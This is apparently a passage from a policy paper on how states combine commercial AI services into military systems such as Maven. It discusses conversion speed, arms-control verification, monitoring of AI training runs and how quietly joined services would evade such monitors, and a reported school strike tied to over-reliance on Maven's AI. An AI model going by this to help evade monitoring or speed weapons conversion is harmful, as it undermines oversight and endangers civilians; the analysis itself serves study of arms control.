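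Probasco's comparison of 20 people using Maven with a staff of 2,000 is the best known, but Maven has changed a great deal since she made it. She gives no source or method for it. The 20 people worked in exercises, against practice targets, while the 2,000 worked in a war. Satellites and networks also improved in the twenty years between the two, and the count of 20 leaves out the companies' engineers. The saving may still be large, but nobody can tell from the comparison how much of it came from joining the parts.

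The army leaders Probasco spoke to wanted a firing unit to make a thousand good decisions an hour, including decisions not to fire on a target. If 20 people shared the work and each decision needed only one of them, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. At that pace, a person may be checking the software's proposal more than making a choice. That would weaken the reassurance Drexler takes from human control, though he is writing about strategy and these decisions are tactical.

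Figures from the Iran war are stronger evidence that American forces used Maven heavily than that it caused their success. Harper (2026) reports in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that Stanley told a conference Maven had helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. That averages about 340 a day, a third of the first day's total. Planners may have prepared many of the first day's targets in advance, and aircraft and munitions limit the number of strikes however fast the software runs.

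None of the figures measures how often the targets were the right ones. Bloomberg reported that an American strike hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab, killing at least 123 children, and that officers had relied too much on Maven's AI. Sankar disputes that account and thinks human error is more likely, but the final report he refers to had not come out when he spoke.

Maven is weaker in logistics, although civilian logistics services are among the best AI services on the market. Stanley said at the same conference that the department was very good at tactical uses of its data but not at connecting supply chains, from early suppliers through to the front. The port example suggests a reason. The scheduling method transfers easily, but companies hold much of the data, some of it covering the period before the goods reach the government.

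### Adding a general language model

In November 2024 Palantir announced that it would bring Anthropic's Claude onto classified networks. Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put a model there. Palantir connected Claude to Maven through a software layer that lets a language model use a customer's data and tools. Palantir also built assistants that answer questions about documents, and a way for users to make small tools without writing code. The Pentagon's security staff had to approve what ran on the secret networks.

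Maven limits its general model to working on what the narrow ones produce. Image-recognition models mark objects in satellite pictures and drone video, and the language model looks for patterns across thousands of these marks, summarises reports and suggests courses of action. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, described Claude's role early in 2026 in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* as more like a chatbot's than a free-roaming agent's, with no connection to anything that could launch a weapon.

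An unnamed official credited language models with making targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. CSIS takes both figures from Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven. If the two gains multiply, the total is fiftyfold. A language model can only shorten the steps it takes part in. If it speeds up 80% of a process tenfold and the rest is unchanged, the whole takes 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 of the original time, a gain of about 3.6 times. The official's fivefold gain therefore requires the model to have sped up more than 80% of the work left after image recognition.

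Maven grew from more than 20,000 users in May 2025 to about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. In October the Marine Corps told its commands that staff at every level could have accounts, according to The Vanguard USA's *Marine Corps expands Maven Smart System to all echelons*. This growth shows that Maven is long past the experimental stage, though it does not prove that the system has improved results.

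### Replacing the model

The Pentagon banned Anthropic's products in February 2026 because of a dispute over limits on military use. The ban became an accidental test of how easily one general model can replace another. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping the models was simple, and the magazine put the time at minutes. The rest of the work was much slower. In March, Stanley said it would take more than a month just to start the changeover, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Security staff had to approve each replacement, and users had to rebuild the workflows they had designed around Claude.

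Accounts differ on when the changeover ended. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on 10 September that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that Maven had moved "months ago". The department had set a deadline of the end of August, but in October people familiar with the matter told the BBC that it had still been using Claude the week before. TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI. "Nie można po prostu podłączyć i uruchomić"* relays their account, along with Kahn's view that Claude's deep integration with Maven had made quick removal hard. *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports that the department told MeriTalk later that month that it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

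Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic, so he had reason to describe the transition as smooth. Even by his account, the whole department needed more than six months to switch, though changing the model itself took minutes. Urgency might have shortened the transition, but the country was at war and the replacement had to be safe to rely on. Kahn expected users to keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones.

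The replacements came from OpenAI, xAI and Google, and Sankar also named Nemotron, an open-weight model from the chip company Nvidia. Michael said that users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. So the general model was one of the easier parts of the system to replace. The data connections, approvals and users' habits were harder to replace, and a state has to build those itself.

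### General models with few connections

The Pentagon also offers commercial language models directly through a platform called GenAI.mil. The Pentagon's own AI office set up the platform, adapted the models to government use and trained more than 30,000 people. By May 2026 the platform had over 1.2 million users, and Stanley counted 60,000 AI agents that staff had deployed on it.

The public record contains no measurement of the platform's effect on military performance. An official told Vincent anonymously that with a private subscription at home they could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The models are similar, and the official blamed the difference on the platform's lack of connections to their inbox and other software. They also said they could not build agents on it, which is hard to reconcile with Stanley's figure of 60,000 unless access varies between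 offices.

One official's complaint is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the history of Maven, where good models achieved little until engineers connected them to the data and to the decisions that depended on them. A country can give its whole armed forces a powerful general model and get mostly faster paperwork.

### Buying the finished system

Poland bought a ready-made system, Palantir's Maven, rather than assembling its own. Its government signed a five-year contract worth about $300 million on 27 November 2026, according to Calea Europeană's *Ar fi stupid să nu-l folosim* (2026), which relays a report by Politico. Adamowski (2026) writes in *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI* that the purpose is to support military decisions. Poland is to supply the data, the secure computers and the staff, and its defence minister promised that the Polish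 forces would keep control of the servers and access keys. The contract is too new to have produced results.

The minister said he would have chosen a Polish supplier if one had offered comparable capabilities. Cloud services, image recognition and language models are all on sale in Poland, and the ministry is developing two systems of its own that might one day replace Maven. It still preferred to pay an American company, which suggests that a working system is not easy to build even when the parts are on the market. The Dutch army also wants an alternative and has given itself until 2028 to find a European one.

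A rival state that lacks the skill to combine AI services can get a combined system from an ally, so the skill of its own engineers is a poor guide to what it might soon have.

### Mosaic warfare and STITCHES

Maven began with one problem and spread. DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research, has tried to make composition itself a routine military skill, an idea it calls mosaic warfare. *Mosaic Warfare* (Weerts, 2019) contrasts the idea with the tank, a single large machine whose many parts engineers designed for one another. DARPA's Timothy Grayson wanted to combine separate systems into new capabilities instead. Breaking Defense compares the older approach to a jigsaw, in which each piece fits one place, and the newer one to a mosaic, in which the artist can put any tile where it is needed.

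Mosaic warfare mostly joins military parts, such as radars, ships and aircraft, but commercial technology was part of the motive. When DARPA (2015) launched the research programme behind the main tool for joining these parts, it warned that adversaries could buy advanced technology on commercial markets, while complex American weapons took so long to develop that their electronics could be obsolete by the time they were delivered. In *DARPA STO Talks "Architecture on Demand"*, Grayson calls mosaic warfare a federation of programmes, each of which should be useful by itself.

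The joining tool STITCHES links systems that were never meant to work together, without making them adopt a common interface. Engineers describe the messages each system sends and receives, and write small translation rules between pairs of them. The software stores the rules as a network and looks for a path through it (Fortunato, 2016).

Suppose a sensor, a tracker and a display keep time differently. The tracker's clock reads 17 seconds behind the sensor's, and the display's reads 36 seconds behind. Nobody has written a rule from the tracker to the display, but the software can add 17 to get the sensor's time and then subtract 36, which gives

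display time = tracker time + 17 − 36 = tracker time − 19

It then writes the code for the direct conversion. With chains, the number of rules grows only in proportion to the number of systems, as with a central standard. Engineers can also add a new message without asking everyone else to agree.

People still have to understand both ends of every rule, and a chain cannot pass on information that one of its links leaves out. In Fortunato's example, an improved radar can replace an older one immediately, but the rest of the system cannot use the new radar's extra signal until someone upgrades the tracker and writes a rule for that signal.

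Fortunato, the tool's developer, estimated that engineers would need days to prepare each system and hours to set up each new combination. Even if these estimates for his own product are right, the tool saves limited time because it shortens only the work on adapters. Getting access to data and testing still take as long as before.

DARPA's *Creating Cross-Domain Kill Webs in Real Time* (2020) describes the Air Force's test of STITCHES in a large exercise that year. A decision aid compared thousands of ways to respond to an air attack and recommended one to the commander. STITCHES then carried the messages between systems, some of them from different services, and fighters took off to intercept. DARPA's staff approved and installed the software on a secure network in days, a step that often takes months elsewhere in the Pentagon. But the demonstration lasted five days, and DARPA's specialists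 were on hand.

Armed forces were more prepared to try STITCHES than to keep it in service. FedScoop's *DARPA program that could enable JADC2 at risk* warned that the tool might not make it from research to the offices that buy and maintain equipment. Federal News Network reported Grayson as saying that the specialised units needed to support such tools in the field did not exist. According to Carkhuff in *350th Spectrum Warfare Wing and Partners Demonstrate New EMS Capabilities*, the Air Force did test the tool in flight at a base in Arizona. Linking old equipment therefore proved easier than settling who would maintain the links.

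### Narrow services or one general model

This section describes five assemblies, not counting Poland's purchase of a finished product. Maven until 2024 and the equipment that STITCHES linked both joined narrow systems. GenAI.mil offers general models with few connections. Today's Maven combines narrow image recognition with general language models, and the platform in Afghanistan used no AI. The planning services that the Air Force connected in May 2026 would be a third narrow case, since each performed one bounded task, although some of the companies may have built theirs on general models.

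No single general model replaced the collection and ran the operation alone in any of these cases, partly because the first general model reached the Pentagon's classified networks only in late 2024. Models have improved greatly since, so these cases provide little evidence of what a state could do by giving the whole job to one of the strongest models of 2026.

The Pentagon built the first version of Maven from narrow tools, so a government that had renounced single agents could have built it without breaking its word. Most of the parts were not weapons. Image recognition, cloud storage and task-management software all have large civilian markets, and the military purpose came from the data, the procedures and the people who put the parts together.

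### Failures that nobody publishes

All of these systems are American, and most of the accounts come from sources with a reason to describe them favorably. Stanley was testifying to the subcommittee that oversees his work, Palantir sells Maven, and DARPA was reporting on its own demonstration. Probasco is more independent, but she chose Maven as one of the "positive stories" to contrast with the usual complaints about military purchasing. Engineers also rarely write up failed attempts to combine commercial products.

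The effect on the record can be large. Let s be the share of attempts that succeed, a the chance that a success becomes public, and b the chance that a failure does. Then the share of successes among the public cases is

s × a ÷ (s × a + (1 − s) × b)

If 30% of attempts succeed, and 90% of successes but only 10% of failures become public, successes make up 79% of the public cases. A reader who relied on those cases alone would think assembly more than twice as reliable as it is. The reported times also make assembly look faster than it is, because they come from projects that finished.

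Some evidence of failure survives. Since 2019 the Pentagon has been trying to connect the sensors and commanders of all its forces and those of its allies, a wider goal than Maven's. In April 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the department still lacked a framework to guide this work. According to CSIS, the armed services were duplicating one another's efforts and knew too little about the lessons of earlier experiments. That would make it hard for the department to count its own failures.

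Maven worked despite failures along the way. Google left, ECS dropped some companies, soldiers switched off some algorithms and some firms lost money. The project had support from senior officials, a demanding army unit and suppliers willing to work before a contract was final. A project without those advantages would probably have stopped at the image-recognition stage, when the models worked but nobody could use them.

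The selection problem matters more for claims about speed than for claims about possibility. Defenders of the recomposition objection need only one success to show that a state can join commercial services into a military system, and Maven is one. To show that states can do this quickly, they need typical cases, and the public record probably makes the typical case look faster than it is, even though its leading example took years.

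Secrecy has the opposite effect. An armed force that had combined services into an effective cyber weapon would have good reason to hide it, since publicity would help the target fix the flaw it exploited. If only 30% of successes became public in the example above, and the other figures stayed the same, successes would make up 56% of the public cases instead of 79%. They would still be overrepresented, but the missing successes would include the ones a rival most needed to know about.

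## How long conversion takes and how much of it a rival can see

The recomposition objection requires conversion to be fast as well as secret, because secrecy alone does not leave a rival defenceless. A rival can miss the first year of a three-year conversion and still have time to react, but a three-week conversion may be too fast even for a rival that watches closely.

### The warning margin

Conversion time is the time from a decision to turn civilian capability to military use until it works. The warning margin is what remains of that time once a rival has noticed the conversion and responded, for example by strengthening its defences:

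warning margin = conversion time − (time to notice + time to respond)

Suppose a rival needs 3 months to notice a conversion and another 6 months to respond. If the conversion takes 36 months, the rival has 27 months to spare. If it takes 2 months, the rival notices a month after the system starts working and responds 7 months too late.

Rivals rarely know how long a conversion would take, and an average can mislead them. Suppose analysts think there is a 70% chance that it would take 36 months and a 30% chance that it would take 2. The average is 25.8 months, so a rival that needs 9 months to respond would seem to have 16.8 months to spare. But there is a 30% chance that its response would come 7 months late, and a cautious government will plan for that.

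A rival can respond faster by preparing in advance or by converting services of its own. But if conversion takes 2 months, even a rival that needs only one month to respond would be 2 months late, because noticing alone takes longer than the conversion. If it cannot notice sooner, it has to keep its defences ready all the time, which means arming in peacetime. According to the reassurance claim, a services programme would make such arming less likely.

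### The slowest input

A state that combines civilian AI services for military use also needs secret data, trained crews, equipment and permission to use them. If it works on all of these at once, conversion takes as long as the slowest one it has not already prepared.

Suppose new vehicles take 30 months to build, crews take 6 months to train, and access to secret data takes 3 months to arrange. Engineers can combine the narrow AI services in 12 months by hand or in 1 month with AI. The table shows the result for three states, each facing the same rival, which needs 9 months to notice and respond.

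| What the state already has | Conversion time, joining by hand | Conversion time, joining with AI | Rival's warning margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither vehicles nor crews | 30 months | 30 months | 21 months either way |
| Vehicles, but untrained crews | 12 months | 6 months | Falls from 3 to −3 months |
| Vehicles and trained crews | 12 months | 3 months | Falls from 3 to −6 months |

These invented figures show why software recomposition matters most where the hardware already exists. Getting the software ready faster cuts the well-equipped state's conversion time by three quarters but saves no time for a state without vehicles. The figures leave out the final test of the whole system, which cannot start until every part is ready.

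The Pentagon's switch away from Claude followed this pattern, and the slow inputs were security approvals and users' workflows. In cyber work, a state may have almost no slow inputs left. Conversion would then take almost no time, and even a very alert rival could not respond before it was finished.

### Telling military from civilian use

How soon a rival notices depends largely on distinguishability, meaning how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use of a technology. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe divide it into four attributes:

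- **Physical characteristics.** A warship differs from a freighter in size, shape and materials. Some germs with both medical and military uses are microscopic.
- **Development pathways.** Some technologies need the same equipment and methods for both purposes, so a state can go a long way towards a weapon while doing ordinary civilian work.
- **Deployment patterns.** In the 1970s the superpowers launched spacecraft from pads above ground and kept military missiles in underground silos, although the rockets used much the same technology.
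- **Conversion speed.** A slow conversion gives observers longer to spot it.

A fast conversion therefore hurts a rival twice, since it leaves less time to respond and makes the change harder to see.

Vaynman and Volpe also consider embeddedness, which they call "integration": how widely armed forces and the economy use a technology. It is high when the technology has many uses and is easy to adapt from one to another. Embeddedness matters because inspectors can learn more than they came to check. An inspector who visits a civilian drone factory to confirm that it makes no armed drones also sees how many drones the country could build in a war, and perhaps how a company makes its best batteries. Together, the two dimensions define four situations that governments may face when they try to agree on limits.

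| | Military use is easy to tell from civilian use | Military use is hard to tell from civilian use |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Few obstacles. Examples: long-range rockets after 1970, early satellites. | Inspectors need close access but learn little else. Examples: nuclear and chemical technology. |
| **Many uses** | Close access would reveal too much, but states can mostly do without it. Examples: warships, aircraft. | The "dead zone". Inspectors need close access, and it would reveal too much. Examples: cyber weapons, recent drones. |

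Vaynman and Volpe tested this against 24 technologies, which they consider all the distinct weapons and weapon platforms of the modern era. Some technologies changed category over time, so the test covers 29 episodes, five of them in the dead zone. States reached no agreement in four of those five. The fifth produced the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no system for checking compliance.

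They judge that 23 of the 29 episodes strongly support their theory and that none contradicts it. But they scored the technologies themselves, and some cases are weak. For example, they count motor vehicles as strong support, but the absence of treaties on cars and trucks proves little if nobody wanted such a treaty.

The best evidence comes from technologies whose military and civilian versions became easier to tell apart. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch facilities for its space programme as for its missiles, so the United States asked to inspect both, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s space launchers had become larger and military missiles had moved into silos, so American intelligence could tell them apart. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits. Satellite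 surveillance had also improved, but Vaynman and Volpe cite a 1971 intelligence estimate that focused on physical differences between the rockets.

The purposes of satellites, by contrast, became harder to identify. The first satellites did few jobs, and American analysts could tell what they were for. By the 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also dock with one to disable it. Armies and businesses were also relying more on satellites. The superpowers tried to limit anti-satellite weapons in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89, and failed each time. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans considered the shuttle civilian but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to check. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, because some systems built for other missions could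 attack satellites, and that the information inspectors gathered might create an unacceptable risk.

Poor relations between the superpowers may have contributed to these failures, but they were not the whole reason, at least in the first round of talks. That round had stalled well before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, and in June of that year the two governments signed a treaty on long-range missiles, which were easy to distinguish.

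### Where AI services fall

AI is not one of the 24 technologies Vaynman and Volpe studied, so the prediction in their conclusion that states will fail to control military AI is an extrapolation. Their selection rules also exclude components, support and logistics functions, and means of production, and these exclusions would cover most AI services for freight or design. They acknowledge that states have had little to gain from limiting such technologies, so the lack of treaties about them is weak evidence that a treaty would fail. Cyber weapons are the closest match among the technologies they did study.

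AI services do poorly on the first attribute, physical characteristics. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how inspectors under a 1987 treaty measured neutron emissions to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. Experts could check such a measurement against an objective standard, but nothing similar exists for AI. Researchers are trying to work out what a model does from its internal structure, but Fujimoto and Benz think these methods are not yet mature enough to produce evidence that all experts would accept.

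The table scores AI services on each attribute, based on evidence from the Maven Smart System, the Air Force's planning experiments and the cyber tests.

| Attribute | AI services | Can a rival tell? |
|---|---|---|
| Physical characteristics | Civilian and military services can use the same models, chips and data centres. | Hardly at all |
| Development pathways | Most of the work is shared. Secret data and tests against an opponent come late and indoors. | With difficulty |
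| Deployment patterns | Military services use separate secure networks and appear in exercises and contracts. | Sometimes |
| Conversion speed | Days for some cyber work, years if factories must build new equipment. | Depends on the hardware |
| Embeddedness | Both armed forces and businesses use AI for many jobs, and another use costs little. | Inspectors would learn too much |

Outsiders can learn the most from deployment patterns. Anyone could follow Maven's growth through its contracts, exercises and published user numbers. But the United States publishes much more about its armed forces than some of its rivals do, and a secretive state could run a similar system with few outward signs.

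AI services therefore belong in the dead zone, except where a conversion needs a lot of new equipment. Military use of a single agent would be no easier to tell from civilian use, because the agent runs on the same kind of chips and nobody has to join its parts before using it for military work.

A general agent might be less embedded in the economy than the services, since no economy yet depends on one. Katzke and Futerman make this point about superintelligence. Inspectors could then examine a government project to build such an agent without learning much about anything else. If Vaynman and Volpe's theory holds for AI, two governments might find it easier to agree on inspections of that project than of thousands of services in daily use. A services programme might then look less alarming at first but be harder to clear of suspicion. This would change if the agent went on general sale,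 since it would then be as embedded as the services.

### Merchant ships

Governments have faced the problem of quick conversion before. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited their battleships and aircraft carriers. In Article XIV, they also promised not to prepare merchant ships in peacetime for conversion into warships, with one exception for "the necessary stiffening of decks" for guns of up to 6 inches in calibre (*Foreign Relations of the United States*, 1922).

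The article did not limit merchant ships. It protected rivals' warning time by banning the early steps that would have shortened a conversion. The exception for 6-inch guns was a small risk because a freighter armed with them would have been no match for a battleship, which could carry 16-inch guns under the treaty. The heavy guns, the armour and the hull to carry them took the longest to produce. As Vaynman and Volpe point out, a shipyard building a battleship was easy to tell from one building freighters, and the five powers did without inspections.

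The treaty's rules were even looser for support vessels, the maritime equivalent of a logistics service. Article XI exempted troop transports and other ships that helped a fleet without fighting, unless a government had built them as fighting ships or taken them over in peacetime for fighting.

The powers were much stricter about warships they had agreed to scrap. Each navy had to remove the guns, ammunition, fire-control instruments and radio equipment, along with either the side armour and conning tower or the main engines. It could not turn the ship back into a warship, with an exception for some aircraft carriers. These rules in effect list the inputs that navies thought would take longest to replace.

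An AI version of Article XIV would forbid states from connecting civilian services to military networks in peacetime, or preparing the connections. It would be much harder to check than the original, because dock workers can see a stiffened steel deck, but an adapter between two services is a small file that may also have an ordinary civilian use.

### Airliners

Aircraft seemed much quicker to convert than ships. At the League of Nations disarmament conference, which opened in Geneva in 1932, delegates had to decide whether limits on air forces would be any use while countries could turn airliners into bombers. The French delegation claimed that putting weapons on a civil aircraft was enough to make it a military one. The delegation's *Memorandum Relating to the French Delegation's Proposals* (League of Nations, 1932) notes that the conference's Air Commission had agreed to make any limit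 on air forces conditional on preventing the military use of civil aviation.

The memorandum contains an early form of the recomposition objection. The French argued that air forces had to race for greater numbers and power to keep up with advances in civil aviation. On this view, a country could set off an arms race by building better airliners, whatever its intentions.

Since they could not make conversion slower, the French proposed to change who owned the aircraft. International unions would own every transport aircraft above a certain size and divide orders for new ones among the member countries. The companies flying them would recruit pilots from all the members. The League could requisition the fleet at any time, and governments would promise never to do so. Countries could keep smaller civil aircraft. The French left the size limit blank and admitted they might also have to limit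 engine power.

Other delegates took up parts of the idea. A conference paper published later that year by the League of Nations (1932) lists full publicity for civil aircraft among the measures that would support a ban on aerial bombing. In February 1933, according to the Press Association's *Regulation of Aviation*, the British delegate Anthony Eden argued that states could not abolish air forces without international control of civil aviation. The American delegate, Hugh Gibson, objected that his country's geographical position made such control neither feasible nor desirable. The British were also divided, and Hansard (1933) records that in the House of Commons that week Harold Balfour pointed to the importance of aviation to the Empire and asked the government not to agree to such control without a prolonged inquiry.

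Even single components caused disputes. *Time* magazine reported that Britain had sold Germany 80 aircraft engines, and that the British government replied curtly when the French embassy suggested the engines might easily end up in bombers. The conference broke up in 1934 without a treaty.

The French presented no trials showing how well a converted airliner would perform as a bomber. They also had a special reason to worry about Germany, which the Treaty of Versailles barred from having an air force but not from running airlines. The episode is therefore better evidence of what governments feared than of how long conversion would take. Several governments believed conversion would be quick, and that belief was enough to complicate any limit on air forces.

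### Reactors and nuclear latency

Governments have studied conversion time most closely for nuclear energy. A country that can enrich uranium or extract plutonium for its power stations has nuclear latency, an unused ability to make weapons, because the same plants can produce material for a bomb. Such a country already has the input that takes longest to obtain. According to a 1957 CIA report quoted by Vaynman and Volpe, a country with fairly large civilian reactors and processing plants needs "only relatively little investment" to start a weapons programme.

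The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, makes pessimistic assumptions when it estimates conversion time. According to its glossary, quoted in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the agency assumes that the state already has the secret facilities it needs, has tested its processes on dummy components, and has made and tested every non-nuclear part of the bomb. The estimate therefore covers only the time needed to turn the nuclear material into bomb components.

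The IAEA's rule is that detection time, the longest that a diversion of material should go unnoticed, should roughly match conversion time. In the worst case this leaves no time to respond. If conversion takes C months, detection also takes C months and the response takes R months, then

warning margin = C − (C + R) = −R

With a response time of 6 months, other governments would be 6 months late even though the inspectors had met their target. In *Sometimes Major Violations of Nuclear Security Get Ignored*, Gilinsky uses a stricter meaning of "in time", under which governments must learn of a violation early enough to stop the bomb effort. He also explains that inspections aim to deter violations, and the chance of being caught earlier than the worst case may deter a state.

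American law comes closer to requiring a positive margin. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, officials who approve the reprocessing of certain nuclear fuel abroad must give foremost consideration to whether the United States would learn of a diversion "well in advance" of the time the state could make a weapon. The government nevertheless gave some trading partners long-term consent to reprocess fuel. The GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, considered the government's interpretation of the rule legally permissible. Greenberg (2019), in *U.S. Law, Advance Consents for Reprocessing and the "Timely Warning" Standard*, describes a systematic dismantling of the standard over the same period. If he is right, trade policy can erode a warning margin even when the technology stays the same.

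Many states have nonetheless accepted nuclear inspections, which have given some reassurance. In 1967 West German officials feared that the Soviet Union would use inspectors for industrial spying. But they also recognised that inspections would let Moscow confirm that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb, which would give Moscow less reason to attack. Nuclear inspections worked partly because of two advantages that AI services lack: a bomb needs a scarce material that inspectors can weigh, and nuclear plants reveal little about the rest of an armed force.

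### Virtual arsenals

New equipment is the slowest and most visible part of a conversion, so it gives a rival most of its warning. In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper from the late 1990s, Gubrud considered what would happen if production became very fast. He was writing mainly about molecular manufacturing, an imagined technology in which tiny machines build products, including copies of themselves, molecule by molecule. He warned that secret, untested and even "virtual" arsenals would undermine states' confidence that they could resist an attack. By "virtual" he seems to have meant weapons that a state could produce quickly but had not yet made.

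Gubrud argued that a state with such an economy could multiply its forces many times over at low cost, and that a very large gap between what it could build and what it had built was unlikely to last. Rivals would fear starting late. If two states have equal resources and each can double its forces in a fixed time, the first to start leads by a ratio of

2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

Suppose the rival starts 9 months late because it needed 3 months to notice and 6 to respond. If forces double every 24 months, the leader has 1.3 times as many weapons when the rival begins. If they double every 6 months, it has 2.8 times as many, and if they double every month, 512 times as many. The same delay matters little in a slow-growing economy but could decide a war in a very fast-growing one.

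He thought advanced AI could cause the same trouble without molecular machines, because a fully automated production system can in principle build more of itself, although more slowly. He noted that people had slowed the Cold War arms race by getting tired, making mistakes and resisting orders, and that automated designers and factories would remove these limits.

Nearly thirty years later, nobody has built the molecular machines he described. AI has sped up software work far more than mining, power supply or heavy manufacturing, so physical inputs are still the slowest part of making most weapons. But a state can already keep part of an arsenal in virtual form, as tested designs, supply plans and ready-made connections between services. These cost little to store and do not appear in any count of tanks or aircraft. The more flexible the state's civilian factories are, the faster it can turn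 the stored designs into equipment.

Gubrud was fairly hopeful about verifying limits on production. States could promise not to build weapons on a massive scale or prepare the facilities to do so, and could let their treaty partners monitor them. He thought they should agree on this in peacetime, since governments in a confrontation would be much less willing to accept inspectors. Large factories are hard to hide, so monitoring might work for equipment, but it would do little about stored files.

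### What better monitoring reveals

Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that better monitoring may make agreement harder, even though it seems the obvious remedy when rivals have trouble seeing a conversion. He begins with the 1963 nuclear test ban talks. Some underground tests were hard to tell from earthquakes, so each side had to decide how many inspections it would allow. The Soviet Union proposed three a year and the United States wanted seven. They had other differences too, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the only kind that required intrusive checks.

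Daley applies this to an imagined agreement in which the United States and China declare in advance every AI training run above a certain size. Chips would keep tamper-evident records of their use, and a joint body would check those records. He assumes that both governments want to avoid surprises. A government that expected a lead in AI to give it a lasting monopoly would have little reason to take part.

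Over time, records of chip use could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, how reliable a country's data centres are, and how quickly it could gather computing power in an emergency, as well as whether a particular run took place. An analyst could combine them with satellite images, electricity use and job advertisements. AI improves this kind of analysis, so the tools that detect cheating also let a rival learn more from the records of a country that complies. A government must also consider what a rival might learn from stored records with better tools in the future.

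Daley describes a vicious circle:

1. A government that fears spying limits the data it shares.
2. The other side becomes less certain that it is complying.
3. Opponents of the agreement use the uncertainty to demand stricter checks.
4. Stricter checks increase the fear of spying.

He wants inspected states to be able to verify what monitors collected, kept and passed on, which is one aim of structured transparency. He accepts that this would only slow the circle. No agreement of the kind he describes exists, so his argument draws on the history of arms control. It is uncertain how strong the circle would be in practice.

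Even if both sides solved this problem, a monitor of training would learn almost nothing directly about how a state joins services that it has already trained. Suppose the agreement covers runs above 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A model that uses a trillion parameters for each word or word fragment needs about two trillion operations to process one. If engineers built and tested a joined system by having such a model process a billion of them, equivalent to several thousand books, they would use

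10⁹ × 2 × 10¹² = 2 × 10²¹ operations

That is 0.002% of the threshold, and it is not training. Daley concedes that models can gain abilities without a new training run, for example by using more computing power to reason through each problem. Someone can connect a planning service to an army's supply records without changing either model.

A training monitor would still learn when a country was producing stronger components. In the tests by Kim's group, capable specialists mattered more than a capable orchestrator, so a large new training run may mean that later combinations will be better. But the monitor couldn't tell from the run what the state will combine, and any company's training of a leading model for ordinary customers would look the same.

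To see services being combined, a monitor would have to know which ones exchange data, for whom and about what. This information is close to a customer list for a freight company, but for an armed force it may be close to a war plan, which no government would hand over. Even with better monitoring of chips, rivals would therefore still rely on ordinary spying, which might reveal a conversion through a talkative contractor or an unusual exercise.

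Even excellent intelligence is less useful when conversion is fast. Daley writes that a regime provides "information, not a warning" if it finds a banned training run only after the state has trained and copied the model. When a state can combine services in weeks, almost any discovery will also come too late to serve as a warning.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that for technologies in the dead zone, states should focus on behaviour instead of capability. They could agree not to take certain actions and watch for the effects of breaches, without inspecting anyone's software. As they admit, a state can respond to a breach only after the damage is done, so the idea may suit only countries that could still retaliate.

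## Limits on recombining services, and the plan to use them for defence

If rivals cannot rely on detecting a conversion to military use in time, a government that wants to reassure them could make its services harder to combine. AI companies already restrict what customers may do with their products, and Drexler has suggested dividing capabilities among organisations so that none holds the full set. He has also proposed a more ambitious plan, in which states accept that services can be combined and use them to build defences that make attack pointless. Limits on combining services should be tested against a government that wants to get round them, because one that means to comply barely needs them.

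### When a supplier refuses

AI companies limit the use of their systems both contractually, through terms of service, and technically, for example by training a model to decline certain requests. The dispute that led the Pentagon to ban Anthropic's products in 2026 tested both kinds of limit against a powerful customer.

The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises the account Anthropic gave in a court petition. The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a policy written for government, and in September it insisted on being able to use the model for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it then dropped every restriction except two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February 2026 President Trump and Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, announced that they would remove the company from the government's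 supply chain. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Hegseth formally declared it a supply chain risk days later. The Pentagon's chief information officer then gave staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and barred contractors from using them in defence work.

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged him in two courts. In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, called one designation "illegal and baseless". She found that the government had retaliated against the company for criticising it in public, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. In September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law in that case covers anyone who might "manipulate" how a product works, and the majority held that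 training a model to refuse tasks counts as manipulation. The judges saw no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but considered them irrelevant, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a review of the ruling by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, notes that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with the government's version of Claude after delivery. The court thought it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates. Under this ruling, a developer that builds a limit more firmly into its model gives the government stronger legal grounds for excluding it.

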